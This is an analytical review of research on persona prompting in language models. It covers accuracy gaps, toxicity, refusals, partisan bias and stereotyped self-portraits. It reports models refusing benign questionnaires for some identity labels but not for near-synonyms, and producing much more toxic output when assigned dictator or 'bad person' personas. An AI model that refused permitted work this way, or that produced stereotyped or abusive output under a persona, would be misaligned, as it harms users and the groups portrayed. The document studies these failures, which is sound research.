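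Suppose a model scores five points lower in chemistry when it answers as a historian, and also when it answers as a Muslim. Historians are trained in history, so it is reasonable to expect them to know less chemistry than chemists. Someone who wants a convincing historian for a game might even want the mistakes. Being Muslim implies nothing about how much chemistry a person knows, so if that loss is more than noise, it has to come from an association the model has learned between Muslims and ignorance of chemistry.

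The lower scores of some ChatGPT-3.5 personas don't look like realistic imitation. Groups do differ in average test results, for example because they have had unequal access to schooling, so a persona that scored lower might be statistically accurate. But most people would fail an exam in college chemistry or professional law, and the model lost nothing when it answered as "a human". Its performance dropped only for certain kinds of human, and it did even worse as a physically disabled person than as "an average human". A researcher who wants a persona to make a group's typical mistakes would have to check them against data from that group.

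The difference between roles and identities does not fully explain which personas change accuracy. Education level is closer to a group identity than to a role, since having a degree involves no duties to anyone, but the label is directly about knowledge, so we would expect it to affect accuracy. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that average MMLU accuracy rose with education level, from high-school leavers to people with a college education to graduates. In the 2025 experiments, each additional level added 0.7 points on average, although the graduate persona did not fit the sequence. The largest Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models followed the expected order on 51% to 88% of tasks, while the Qwen models mostly showed no significant order. Luz de Araujo and colleagues count following the expected order as a success.

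The models have modest success at imitating education levels. They score higher as a graduate than as someone who left school at eleven, but only by a few points on a physics exam, and the real difference would be far larger. Whether the lower score is desirable depends on the use. A novelist may want an uneducated character to get physics wrong, but a user who chose the persona for its plain speech would still want the right answer.

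Unlike some other social roles, "mother" doesn't indicate how well someone would do in a law exam, so an accuracy gap between "mother" and "father" would be as hard to justify as one between "woman" and "man". Zheng and colleagues found that masculine family and relationship roles produced slightly better results than feminine ones, and that gender-neutral roles produced better results than both. These differences were small, but the meanings of the words don't justify them.

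Disabilities also differ in whether they should affect a persona's answers. A physical disability has no bearing on a written history question, so the 64% drop that Gupta and colleagues found in world history was a bias. A persona with dyscalculia, a learning disability that makes arithmetic difficult, could reasonably make more mistakes in mental arithmetic, but it should know as much history as any other persona.

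Whether a change in accuracy is defensible therefore depends on both the label and the task. It is defensible if the label implies something about the knowledge or ability the task requires and the change goes in the implied direction. Occupations often meet these conditions, while races, religions and genders rarely do, so the division between roles and identities is a good first guess. Of the tests for a social role, though, only the knowledge test matters in an exam.

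### Whether the effect has shrunk

On ordinary exam questions, the large drops reported in 2023 are much smaller in stronger models. Gupta and colleagues found early signs of this when they tested 12 of their personas on other models. With GPT-4-Turbo, five of the 12 differed significantly from "a human", and the gaps between paired personas were mostly within 20%. But a later release was not always better, since the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than the June version, with significant drops for all 12 personas.

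Luz de Araujo and Roth found a similar difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The gap between the best and worst personas, averaged over three datasets, was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 points for GPT-4. On one dataset, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's gap was 38.56 points. Its best persona on that test was an asexual person, and its worst was a person with a fascist ideology.

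The direction of the effects also varied between studies. Gupta and colleagues found significant drops for the atheist persona on more than four-fifths of their tests. In the later study, which used a newer version of GPT-3.5, different datasets and a plainer instruction, "person of atheism belief" had the highest average accuracy of all the personas. A fixed stereotype of atheists in the model would not easily produce both results.

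Later tests of demographic personas mostly show small differences between personas. *From Single to Societal* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, differed by only 2.2% between the best and worst gender personas. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, labels on commonsense and sentiment tasks were nearly identical across personas.

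Gaps of this size may come from the test settings rather than the persona. Guerra-Solano and Li ran 41 personas under 48 combinations of persona wording, question format and temperature (which controls randomness). Between two combinations chosen at random, the same persona's score differed by an average of 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Which personas scored best and worst also changed with the settings. They tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the largest models may be steadier.

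A persona's identity might reasonably help a model answer questions about culture. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about the customs of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria and tested personas such as a professor and a widowed woman from either of two Igbo states. Scores differed by at most 0.8 points between personas for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models they class as frontier models. The choice of state made almost no difference to any model's score, but each question had the same correct answer for both states, so the test was unlikely to detect knowledge specific to one state.

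The smaller models' scores depended more on whether they had a persona than on which one. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.1 to 12.8 points with every persona, while AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained on African data, lost about five or six points with each. The professor persona helped Llama most, but academic status can't explain why the widow persona also helped. Hu and colleagues found something similar in two models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output. Any persona improved their ratings in reasoning, coding and science, and matching the expert to the subject added little or nothing.

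Personas have had larger effects on tasks where a model has to act over many steps. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B with 23 personas on a card game, online shopping, household tasks in a simulated home, system commands and database queries. Scores on the two technical tasks usually changed by 2 to 5 points. In the card game, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 with no persona to 45.0 with the persona of a person from Africa.

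These results need careful interpretation because the no-persona condition left out the whole opening exchange that assigned the persona, including a stock reply from the assistant. In the card game, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 did worse under all six race and origin personas, including the white and European ones, so the exchange may have caused part of the drop. It can't explain everything, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.0 as a white person after the same exchange. The effects are large and hard to defend, but they don't follow one stereotype across models. Qwen3, for example, did worst as a white person, scoring 37.9.

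Cao and colleagues also included personas for eight occupations and other social positions, from professor to labourer, and these changed scores on the household tasks. DeepSeek-V3 did better as a doctor, GPT-4o-mini did worst as a labourer, and Qwen3 did best as a student and worse as a developer. Being a doctor doesn't make a person better at finding an object in a kitchen, so the gain is as unjustified as the losses under racial or religious personas. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether those models still make such mistakes in long tasks.

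## Hostile speech, partisan reasoning and refusals

Researchers use the term "persona bias" for two different problems. Gupta and colleagues use it for the model's assumptions about the group it plays, for example that a physically disabled person can't do algebra. These assumptions wrong the group named in the prompt. Wan and colleagues use the term for how much the harmfulness of the model's replies depends on the persona. In this case, the
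people wronged are those the persona talks to or about.

A single reply can insult both its target and the group the model is imitating. Wan and colleagues told ChatGPT to speak like a lower-class person and showed it a crude remark about a woman called Rachel. It answered with another slur and a call to kick her out. The reply also insults lower-class people, because the prompt contained no instruction to be abusive. A test of hostile speech therefore partly measures what the model assumes about the persona.

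### Insults on request

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, assigned 90 personas to the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Most were historical figures, and the rest were 12 ordinary names and nine plain descriptions such as "a good person". The researchers usually asked each persona five times to say something bad about a target, such as a country, a religion or a profession. They scored the replies with Perspective API, an automatic classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. They kept only the highest of the five scores, so the results reflect a persona's most toxic reply about each target rather than its typical one.

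ChatGPT without a persona mostly declined these requests and averaged 0.11. With the persona "a good person" it averaged 0.06, and with "a bad person" 0.62. Among the historical figures, dictators averaged 0.40, journalists 0.29, sportspeople 0.24, politicians from democracies 0.18 and businesspeople 0.15.

The personas in this ranking are all named individuals, grouped by occupation. The sportspeople include Muhammad Ali, and the journalists include Andrew Breitbart. The result for "journalists" is an average over 12 particular people, so we can't infer from it what the prompt "You are a journalist" would do.

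The figures' gender and party made little difference. Toxicity averaged 0.26 for men and 0.22 for women, and 0.27 for Republican politicians and 0.25 for Democrats. Individual reputations mattered more. Among male politicians, scores ranged from 0.13 for Nelson Mandela to 0.35 for Richard Nixon. Deshpande and colleagues also asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and its estimates correlated strongly with toxicity (0.7). The model's output seems to have reflected its positive or negative associations with each person, which is why the researchers warn that it could defame the people the model imitates.

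Toxicity also depended on the request. Across personas, it averaged 0.28 when the prompt was "Say something bad about" a target and 0.17 when it was "Say something about" the target. Even with the neutral wording, more than 8% of replies scored above 0.5. When the model completed phrases taken from existing text, toxicity averaged 0.16 with dictator personas and 0.09 with no persona. The paper's headline finding of a sixfold increase in toxicity therefore fairly describes what a malicious user could get, but overstates what an ordinary user would see.

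### Jobs and identities compared

Wan and colleagues' audit allows a better comparison because its persona set, UniversalPersona, contains job labels, group labels and named people. Four models replied to lines of dialogue as each persona. Automatic classifiers then passed or failed each reply on five measures, where a higher pass rate means safer replies.

On four of the five measures, the average across personas and models was within about a point of the result without a persona. On the fifth, the pass rate for replies to highly toxic prompts fell from 87.6% to 83.1%.

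The table averages the scores that Wan and colleagues published for ChatGPT on offensiveness, grouped by type of persona.

| Persona type | Average share of inoffensive replies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 93% | |
| Industries | 98% | Medical 96%, aerospace 98% |
| Specific jobs | 94% | Comedian 79%, plumber 84%, lawyer 96% |
| Gender, race, sexual orientation, religion | 92% | Pansexual 80%, Black 85%, Hindu 98% |
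| Political figures | 94% | Adolf Hitler 85%, Barbara Jordan 97% |
| First names with a country | 97% | Muhammad 98%, Yumi 97% |

The average for specific jobs leaves out "sewer", which scored 48%. Wan and colleagues list it as a profession, but ChatGPT probably read "speak like a sewer" as a reference to drains.

The gap between jobs and identities is only two points, while the labels within each type differ by almost 20, so the type of label is a poor predictor of how offensive ChatGPT will be. As with accuracy, the two types differ in whether the label can justify the result. A comedian persona that offends someone may be playing the role well, since comedians are often rude as part of the job, but nothing about being pansexual calls for more offensive replies.

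The racial differences were larger with toxic prompts. ChatGPT passed about 74% of the time as a Black or African American person and 96% as a White person. The gap by social class was even wider, at 67% for a lower-class person and 97% for a middle-class one. Some of the racial gap may come from the scoring, since toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of African American English. But a model that responds to the word "Black" by switching to dialect and swearing is relying on a stereotype, however its output is scored.

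The "stereotype agreement" scores need more caution. Wan and colleagues gave the model a stereotyped sentence and counted any reply with negative or neutral sentiment as a pass. ChatGPT passed 90% of the time as an atheist, 20% as a Christian and 14% as a marketer. ChatGPT probably writes marketers and Christians as cheerful people, and a cheerful reply fails the test even if it rejects the stereotype. This is more plausible than marketers agreeing with stereotypes more than anyone else. On a separate measure of respect for others, the Christian persona passed 86% of the time and the atheist 38%.

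With all five measures combined, ChatGPT's scores varied most between religions, and more between jobs than between races or genders. The scores of Vicuna, a smaller open model, varied most between races and almost the least between jobs. These results don't support a general rule that identity labels make a model more hostile than job labels do.

### Favouring one's own group

Luz de Araujo and Roth used BBQ to examine which groups the bias is against. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions that each mention two people from different groups. In half of the questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown".

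The bias score starts from the answers that name one of the two people. If b of n such answers follow the stereotype, the score is

s = 2(b/n) − 1

The score s runs from −1, when every answer contradicts the stereotype, to 1, when every answer follows it. With 60 stereotyped answers out of 100, s is 0.2. For questions without enough information, s is multiplied by the share of those questions the model gets wrong, so a model that correctly answers "unknown" isn't penalized. The final score is the average of the scores for questions with and without enough information.

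All 18 personas whose groups appear in BBQ ranked better on bias against their own group than on overall bias, and 12 of them tied for first place. The Christian persona ranked 169th out of 193 on overall bias but first on bias against Christians.

All 18 also ranked worse on accuracy when the questions concerned their own group. Suppose a question says only that a Muslim and a Christian were at an airport, and asks which of them helped a lost child. A Muslim persona that chooses the Muslim lowers its bias score, because the answer goes against a stereotype, but the correct answer is "unknown". Luz de Araujo and Roth found that personas generally named their own group more often when the text gave no answer, especially where doing so contradicted the stereotype.

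That is closer to favouritism than to fairness, and it resembles Tajfel's early experiments, in which participants gave more to their own group. None of the 18 personas is an occupation, so the test can't show whether a nurse persona would favour nurses.

### Which personas a model refuses

Models sometimes refuse to adopt a persona. Luz de Araujo and Roth searched the replies of seven models for phrases that signal a refusal, and found that refusal rates differed widely between near-synonyms. Gemma-7b refused 28.7% of prompts as a "black person" and 3.0% as an "african-american person". On questionnaires about attitudes such as altruism and racist beliefs, GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse "black person" as "african-american person", and three times as likely to refuse "homosexual person" as "gay person".

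The two labels in each pair aren't perfect synonyms. Not every Black person is American, and many people find "homosexual" clinical or hostile. But neither difference justifies declining a questionnaire about altruism. Perhaps the models have learned to treat certain words as warning signs because those words appear more often in abusive text.

The stated reasons for refusing were also inconsistent. When playing the Austrian far-right politician Jörg Haider, GPT-4 refused 98% of the attitude questions on the ground that it couldn't answer as a real person. It refused only 23% when playing Rosa Luxemburg, who was also a real person.

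In all seven models, refusal rates also varied more across specific professions than across the paraphrases of "helpful assistant". The jobs refused most often differed from model to model, whereas the pattern for identities was often similar across models. "Black person" was the most refused racial label in five of the seven models, and "straight person" was the least refused sexual orientation in six. Inconsistent refusals to play a job are a minor problem, but if several models refuse to play the same minority, a simulated survey will lose that group's answers, and a user who wants a gay character will get one less often than a user who wants a straight one.

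Some differences in refusal rates are sensible. The models refused a persona with a fascist ideology most often, 10.5% of the time on average, followed by a nationalist one at 3.9%. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest that these refusals may be desirable because such personas are more likely to lead to harmful output.

### Taking a side in politics

A political identity differs from most other demographic identities because it consists largely of opinions. Being a woman or being Black does not require any particular view on taxes, but a Republican persona that agreed with Democrats about everything would portray Republicans inaccurately.

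Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) drew on social identity theory in *Persona Setting Pitfall*. They gave GPT-4o six statements of Republican values and six of Democratic values, each 100 times, and scored its agreement from −3 to 3.

| | No persona | Republican persona | Democratic persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican statements | −1.53 | 0.90 | −2.54 |
| Democratic statements | 2.43 | −0.54 | 2.84 |

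Dong and colleagues define ingroup bias as the change in agreement with the persona's own side, and outgroup bias as the change in agreement with the other side. For the Republican persona, agreement with its own side rises from −1.53 to 0.90, a change of 2.43, and agreement with the other side falls from 2.43 to −0.54, a change of −2.97. For the Democratic persona, the changes are 0.41 and −1.02. They conclude that outgroup bias is at least as strong as ingroup bias.

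The Democratic figures don't support that conclusion well. Without a persona, GPT-4o already scored 2.43 on the Democratic statements, so its agreement could rise by only 0.57 before reaching the top of the scale. Its agreement with the Republican statements could fall by more than that.

The word "bias" also overstates what the experiment measured. One of the Democratic statements is that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a criminal offence, which someone can reject without any hostility to Democrats. The prompt gave the model part of the answer by telling it that it was a Republican who believed in fewer government services and the free market. When Dong and colleagues used only the party label, or only the policy belief, the shifts went the same way but were much smaller.

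Motivated reasoning is a stronger charge than holding partisan opinions, because it means handling evidence differently depending on whether the conclusion is welcome. Suppose a model reads a table of crime figures from cities with and without a gun ban. One version of the table supports the ban and the other counts against it, but the arithmetic is equally difficult. If a Republican persona makes more mistakes when the figures support the ban, and a Democratic persona makes more when they count against it, their identities are affecting their reasoning as well as their opinions.

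AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, cite earlier research in which assigning a persona produced reasoning that suited the persona's identity. Models may not do this in the way people do. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political studies with what they call base LLMs, and the models did not behave as people would be expected to. A persona might bring a model closer to human behaviour, but a similar answer wouldn't prove that a similar process produced it.

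Politics also affects how a persona judges other people's hostility. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* compared how personas labelled 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. It measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance. With Mistral-Medium, alpha was 0.57 among political personas and at least 0.83 within every other category, such as race or religion. On a post that may have mocked white South Africans, the left-wing persona chose "offensive" and the right-wing persona "normal".

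With two of the three models, the right-wing persona's labels were clearly closer to the human annotators' labels than the left-wing persona's were. All the models tended to rate posts as worse than the annotators did, so a persona that rated posts less harshly would agree with the annotators more, even if it was no better at recognizing hate speech.

### What agents choose to do

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested how personas act rather than what opinions or labels they give. A model first wrote a short biography for someone with a given gender, race or political ideology. An agent with that biography then had to choose whether to leave home before a possible flood, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about a rival candidate, or whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber. There were 100 agents for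 each gender, race and ideology in each situation.

The choices of GPT-4o's agents differed significantly between groups in 11 of the 12 combinations of situation and type of label. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates averaged 55 percentage points. Every Black and Native American agent joined the protest, but only one of the 100 Asian agents did. Of 200 conservative agents, 198 chose to be plumbers.

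Li and colleagues told GPT-4o what choice a person had made and asked it directly which group the person probably belonged to. It usually answered "unknown", and it showed a significant bias in only one of the 12 combinations. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap for disability between direct answers and role-play.

However, the method encourages stereotyping. In the flood scenario, the instructions for writing the biography ask how likely the person would be to evacuate and under what circumstances, so the biography may determine the agent's choice before the agent gets the warning. Li and colleagues tested this by giving agents either a name and a label alone or a biography written without that question. The gender and racial differences in the flood scenario disappeared in both cases. The effects of political labels depended less clearly on the biography.

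The agents' choices are also inconsistent across types of label. In the flood situation, 73% of the agents with a gender label left home, but only 39% of those with a political label did. Every conservative and liberal also has a gender, so these two rates can't both describe the same public. GPT-4o seems to have treated the one attribute it was given as if it defined most of the person.

### Smaller models in 2026

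AlDahoul and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano in a preprint of October 2026. They told each model to pretend to be a persona, such as a 25-year-old Black male, and showed it 300 false and 300 true headlines. The model then described the persona's reaction by picking a word on each of six scales, one of which offered calm, neutral or angry. The 12 personas combined two ages, two genders and three races, and the prompts were otherwise identical.

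The models gave Black personas more negative reactions than White personas in 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons. The pattern also held for headlines unrelated to race. Asian and female personas also mostly got more negative reactions, and the effect of age depended on the model.

The researchers also presented each headline labeled as confirmed true or false by fact-checkers. Without a persona, three of the four models changed from a mostly negative to a mostly positive tone when a headline was labeled false. The labels did not remove the racial gap.

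This is a milder problem than the abuse reported in 2023. A Black persona that expresses anxiety about the news shows what a model assumes about the group it plays, but it doesn't attack anyone. The four models are small and inexpensive, and larger models may behave differently. Still, the four are recent, and their responses to race shifted in a consistent direction.

### When a partisan persona is accurate

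A defender of partisan personas could argue that much of what is labelled bias here is accurate imitation. Real Republicans agree with Republican statements, and real partisans reason badly about evidence that hurts their side. A persona that did neither would be useless to a social scientist studying polarization.

This argument is right about opinions, and it undermines Dong and colleagues' use of "bias" for a Republican persona that rejects Democratic policies. It is also a reasonable defence of some of the agents' choices. In the research on human behaviour, Li and colleagues found six predictions that more than one study supported, such as that women evacuate more than men, and GPT-4o's agents matched all six.

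But those matches concern only the direction of the differences. A simulation in which 51% of women and 49% of men evacuate would match the prediction about gender, and so would one in which all the women and none of the men do. Li and colleagues call the models' gaps "markedly amplified" but explain that they couldn't compare their sizes with those of the human gaps, because the human studies involved different circumstances. Their search could confirm real differences but not identify false ones, since researchers seldom publish findings that two groups behave alike.

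In the few direct comparisons with people, personas do only moderately well. Luz de Araujo and Roth had personas rate 626 tweets that human annotators had already rated. Annotators with more racist beliefs found tweets attacking Black people less offensive but tweets in African American English more offensive. Most models' personas treated the two kinds of tweet alike. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* found that personas did not match human annotators of the same age group and ethnicity, although it tested sentiment and commonsense questions, not political ones.

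To test how accurately the personas simulate partisans, researchers would have to give them and real Republicans and Democrats identically worded questions, then compare the size of the gaps. On the Republican statements, GPT-4o's two partisan personas were 3.44 points apart. If real partisans were 1.5 points apart, the personas would more than double the real difference. The spread of views within each party matters too, because some Republicans support legal marijuana, and a simulation without them would be wrong even if its average were right.

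Testing motivated reasoning would also require questions with correct answers, such as the table of crime figures. If real Republicans' accuracy falls by ten points when the figures support gun control, an accurate Republican persona's should fall by about ten points too. A persona whose accuracy falls by 40 points is a caricature. The persona should also fail on the kinds of question that mislead real Republicans, rather than just make more mistakes overall.

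## Stereotype and caricature in generated portraits

Accuracy scores and toxicity classifiers detect few faults in a persona's description of itself, because there is no correct answer to check it against and it is usually polite. Two 2023 studies, both led by Myra Cheng at Stanford, test for other faults. One identifies words that a model uses much more for some groups than for others. The other measures how much a persona's identity displaces the topic of the conversation.

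### Markedness

In linguistics, a marked form carries a sign that its plain counterpart lacks. Most English plurals end in -s and singulars have no ending, so the plural is marked. "Lioness" is also marked and can only mean a female, while "lion" covers both sexes. The same asymmetry appears in pairs of words that don't share a root. People ask how old a baby is, but "How young are you?" makes sense only if the speaker already thinks the other person is young.

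In 1982 the linguist Linda Waugh extended the idea to social categories. She noted that masculinity tends to be the default gender, and that American texts often mention people's race when they aren't White but seldom when they are. For example, a newspaper might write "a Black surgeon" in one story but call a White surgeon "a surgeon" in the next.

Linguists have used the word "markedness" so loosely that some would like to drop it. Haspelmath counted twelve senses in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* and argued that plainer terms could replace it. Persona research mostly needs one sense, in which speakers name some groups and leave others as the unstated default.

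### How Marked Personas finds its words

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) turned this idea into a test that needs no ready-made list of stereotypes. They combined five races or ethnicities with three genders to make 15 groups, then gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 six prompts for each group, such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 15 replies to each prompt, which gave them 90 portraits per group from each model, or 2,700 in all.

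"Marked Personas" treats "White" and "man" as the unmarked defaults. It identifies words that appear significantly more often in Black personas than in White personas. For Black women, a word must appear significantly more often than in both the White personas and the personas of men.

Comparing raw word frequencies works badly, as Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn showed with US Senate speeches about abortion. Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times Democrats', which is informative, but their odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high, which probably isn't. A few chance uses of a rare word can produce a large ratio, and a word that only one side uses produces an infinite one.

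Their solution has two parts. It adds counts from a background collection of text, called a prior, which pulls rare words back towards their normal frequency. It then divides the result by its uncertainty. In the version given in the textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, the score for a word in collection i compared with collection j is

δ = log[(fᵢ + α) / (nᵢ + α₀ − fᵢ − α)] − log[(fⱼ + α) / (nⱼ + α₀ − fⱼ − α)]

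σ² ≈ 1/(fᵢ + α) + 1/(fⱼ + α)

z = δ/σ

Here f is the word's count in a collection and n is the collection's total number of words. Similarly, α is the word's count in the background text and α₀ is that text's total number of words, both scaled to give the prior a suitable weight. Each fraction is the word's odds, or its count divided by the count of all other words. Cheng and colleagues used the other portraits as background and kept words with z above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

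Suppose the portraits of Black women and those of White people contain 10,000 words each, and the background text another 10,000. "Resilience" appears 30 times in the first set, 3 times in the second and 10 times in the background. Adding the background counts to each set gives odds of 40/19,960 and 13/19,987, a ratio of about 3.1, so δ is 1.13. The variance is 1/40 + 1/13, or 0.10, so σ is 0.32 and z is about 3.5, which is high enough for the word to pass this comparison.

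Now suppose the counts for "topaz" are 3, 0 and 1. Its odds ratio is 4.0, higher than for "resilience", and δ is 1.39. But the variance is 1/4 + 1, so σ is 1.12 and z is only 1.2, which is too low to conclude anything from three mentions.

When a vocabulary contains thousands of words, some will still pass the 1.96 threshold by chance. But Cheng and colleagues compared their lists with the top words from two other methods and found a lot of overlap, so the main patterns don't depend on this formula.

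### The words, and the human comparison

These are some of the words that set each group's GPT-4 portraits apart.

| Group | Distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, freckles |
| Black | strength, resilience, community, crown |
| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, silky, heritage |
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, religious, traditional, olive |
| Latino or Latina | vibrant, passionate, dancing, family |
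| Men | beard, jawline, sports, jeans |
| Women | delicate, petite, grace, modest |
| Nonbinary people | identity, norms, expectations, pronouns |

Some of the listed words are not stereotypes. "Beard" is a fair word for men, and "an" is on the list for Asian personas, presumably because it comes before "Asian". The kind of word each group gets matters more. The list for White personas has mostly words about hair, eyes and skin, while several of the others include words about heritage, culture or religion. In one GPT-4 portrait, a White man mentions that his skin reddens if he isn't careful with sunscreen. In another, a Middle Eastern nonbinary person wears eyeliner as a nod to Egyptian royalty and has hair that moves like desert sand.

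Cheng and colleagues compared the generated portraits with descriptions from an earlier study, in which Black and White Americans described themselves and also imagined themselves as a member of a given race. They counted words from published lists of Black and White stereotypes. These words made up a larger share of the generated portraits than of the human descriptions, but people used a wider range of them. The models used only those that sound positive, such as "tall" and "athletic".

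This comparison is weaker than the rest of the study because it depends on a fixed word list. GPT-3.5's portraits of White people contained more of the "Black" stereotype words than its portraits of Black people did, and one began by describing White men as generally tall and athletic. The list also fails to detect stereotyping in a portrait built around ancestors and crowns of hair. The evidence that models stereotype more than people do comes from the cruder of the study's two measures and covers only two races.

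The patterns also appeared in short stories that the models wrote about members of the 15 groups. Apart from explicit labels, the words that distinguished unmarked characters were "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and women of colour in particular had dreams and worked hard.

### Why praise can stereotype

None of the top words in the study had a negative sentiment score, but Cheng and colleagues give two reasons to object even to words like "strong" and "resilient".

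Compliments can convey a stereotype when a model applies them to some groups more than others. People generally assume that a remark is relevant, so calling a woman "independent" suggests that independence is worth remarking on in a woman. It would not suggest this if the model called everyone independent. In GPT-3.5's portraits, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black personas.

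Praise for resilience also assumes hardship, so a model that keeps describing Black women as resilient keeps giving them hardships and treats enduring them as part of who they are. Cheng and colleagues cite research linking the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. That research is about an expectation in society, and nobody has measured how much generated portraits add to it. But the argument from distribution doesn't need a measured harm, because if models mostly reserve resilience for Black women, the word comes from the demographic label.

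Stereotyping in generated portraits becomes visible only when the same character recurs across dozens of them. Plenty of Black women are resilient, so there is nothing odd about a single portrait of a resilient Black woman.

The praise may be a by-product of efforts to remove bias. In OpenAI's published rating guide, the criterion closest to stereotyping was whether a reply "denigrates a protected class", so a flattering stereotype would pass. Cheng and colleagues couldn't confirm this explanation because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it trained these models against bias. They suggest that models might instead decline to write such portraits. ChatGPT already often declined on four of the six prompts, but a user could still get a portrait by switching to one of the other two.

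### CoMPosT and the measurement of caricature

Because a self-description invites a persona to talk about its identity, a comment about computers is a better test of whether that identity dominates what the persona says. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) bases its measure of caricature on this idea. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, the four things that define a simulation.

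Perkins (1975) defined a caricature as a depiction that exaggerates the features that distinguish its subject from others. Enlarging a politician's already large nose fits this definition, but adding a random third ear does not. A caricature therefore needs both individuation, which makes the subject recognizable, and exaggeration.

To measure individuation, the researchers had GPT-4 write 100 comments on a topic as a given persona and 100 as "a person". They trained a classifier on 80% of the comments and tested whether it could distinguish the two kinds in the remaining 20%. Accuracy near 50% means the persona made no detectable difference, so there can't be a caricature.

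Individuation alone is no fault. Conservatives and liberals do say different things about gun control. To measure exaggeration, the researchers also had each persona write with no topic at all, which shows what the model produces when it has only the identity to go on. They used the weighted log-odds method to find the words that separate these comments from an ordinary person's comments on the topic. From the two sets of words they built an axis, with the persona at one end and the topic at the other. If c is the average similarity of a set of comments to the persona's end of that axis, the score is

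exaggeration = [c(persona on topic) − c(person on topic)] / [c(persona, no topic) − c(person on topic)]

A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as "a person" does, and 1 means it responds as if it had been given no topic. For example, if the three similarities were 0.05 for the persona on the topic, −0.20 for "a person" on the topic and 0.30 for the persona alone, the score would be 0.25/0.50, or 0.5.

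The researchers tested 15 personas: the neutral "person" and 14 others defined by race, gender, age or political ideology. In simulated forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. In simulated interviews, the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona in the top five. The man and woman personas scored lowest. When the topic was computers and electronics, the nonbinary persona wrote about issues related to being nonbinary, while the neutral "person" wrote about the devices.

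General topics produced more caricature than specific ones, and uncontroversial topics more than controversial ones. The five topics with the most caricature were health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. When the researchers made the topic of health more specific in five steps, the scores fell. A prompt about "health" gives the model little to write about besides the persona label, whereas a prompt about overcoming a fear of driving supplies a specific subject.

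A portrait can be stereotyped and still get a low exaggeration score. When given no topic, GPT-4's "woman" praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning routine easier, but the persona scored low because it stayed on topic when given one. The Asian persona also scored fairly low, even though the self-descriptions of Asian women in *Marked Personas* were among the most stereotyped. The score also compares the model's texts only with each other, so it can show that an identity dominates a comment, but not how often real people of that identity would bring it up.

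### What people write about themselves

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares people's descriptions of themselves with those of model personas, focusing on race. In the study, 126 Americans answered six open questions about themselves, including their average day, their values and their skills. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same questions as matching personas. Some prompts gave only the participant's race, and others added details up to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

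The table gives some of the words that distinguished each group and a score for how varied the answers within the group were. The models' variety scores come from the prompts that gave only race.

| Group | Words in generated texts | Words in human texts | Variety, generated | Variety, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, jazz | analytical, tech, friends | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Native American | ancestor, elders, wisdom | business, festival, native | 1.10 | 1.91 |
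| Asian | immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, anime, patient | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, arroz | technical, science, god | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| White | midwest, hiking, honesty | husband, southern, children | 1.68 | 1.92 |

The variety scores measure how much the answers differ in meaning. They are larger than the published formula allows for groups of this size, so they must have been rescaled, and only comparisons between them are informative. Human answers were about equally varied for every race, and the models came close to that level of variety only for White personas.

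The researchers also computed a "novelty" score, the gap between the variety within a group and the variety of the whole collection. For the human groups it was between 0.01 and 0.05. Each racial group was nearly as varied as everyone together, so knowing someone's race helps very little in predicting how they will describe themselves. For generated texts the score ranged from 0.06 for White personas to 0.33 for Native American ones. These higher scores mostly reflect the same lack of variety within groups, because the score rises as that variety falls, though the researchers interpret them as exaggerated differences between races.

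Full profiles raised average variety slightly, from 1.62 with race alone to 1.71, compared with 1.91 for people. The marked racial vocabulary persisted even when the model was given a persona's job and relationship status. The praise also persisted, with one sentiment classifier giving Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias".

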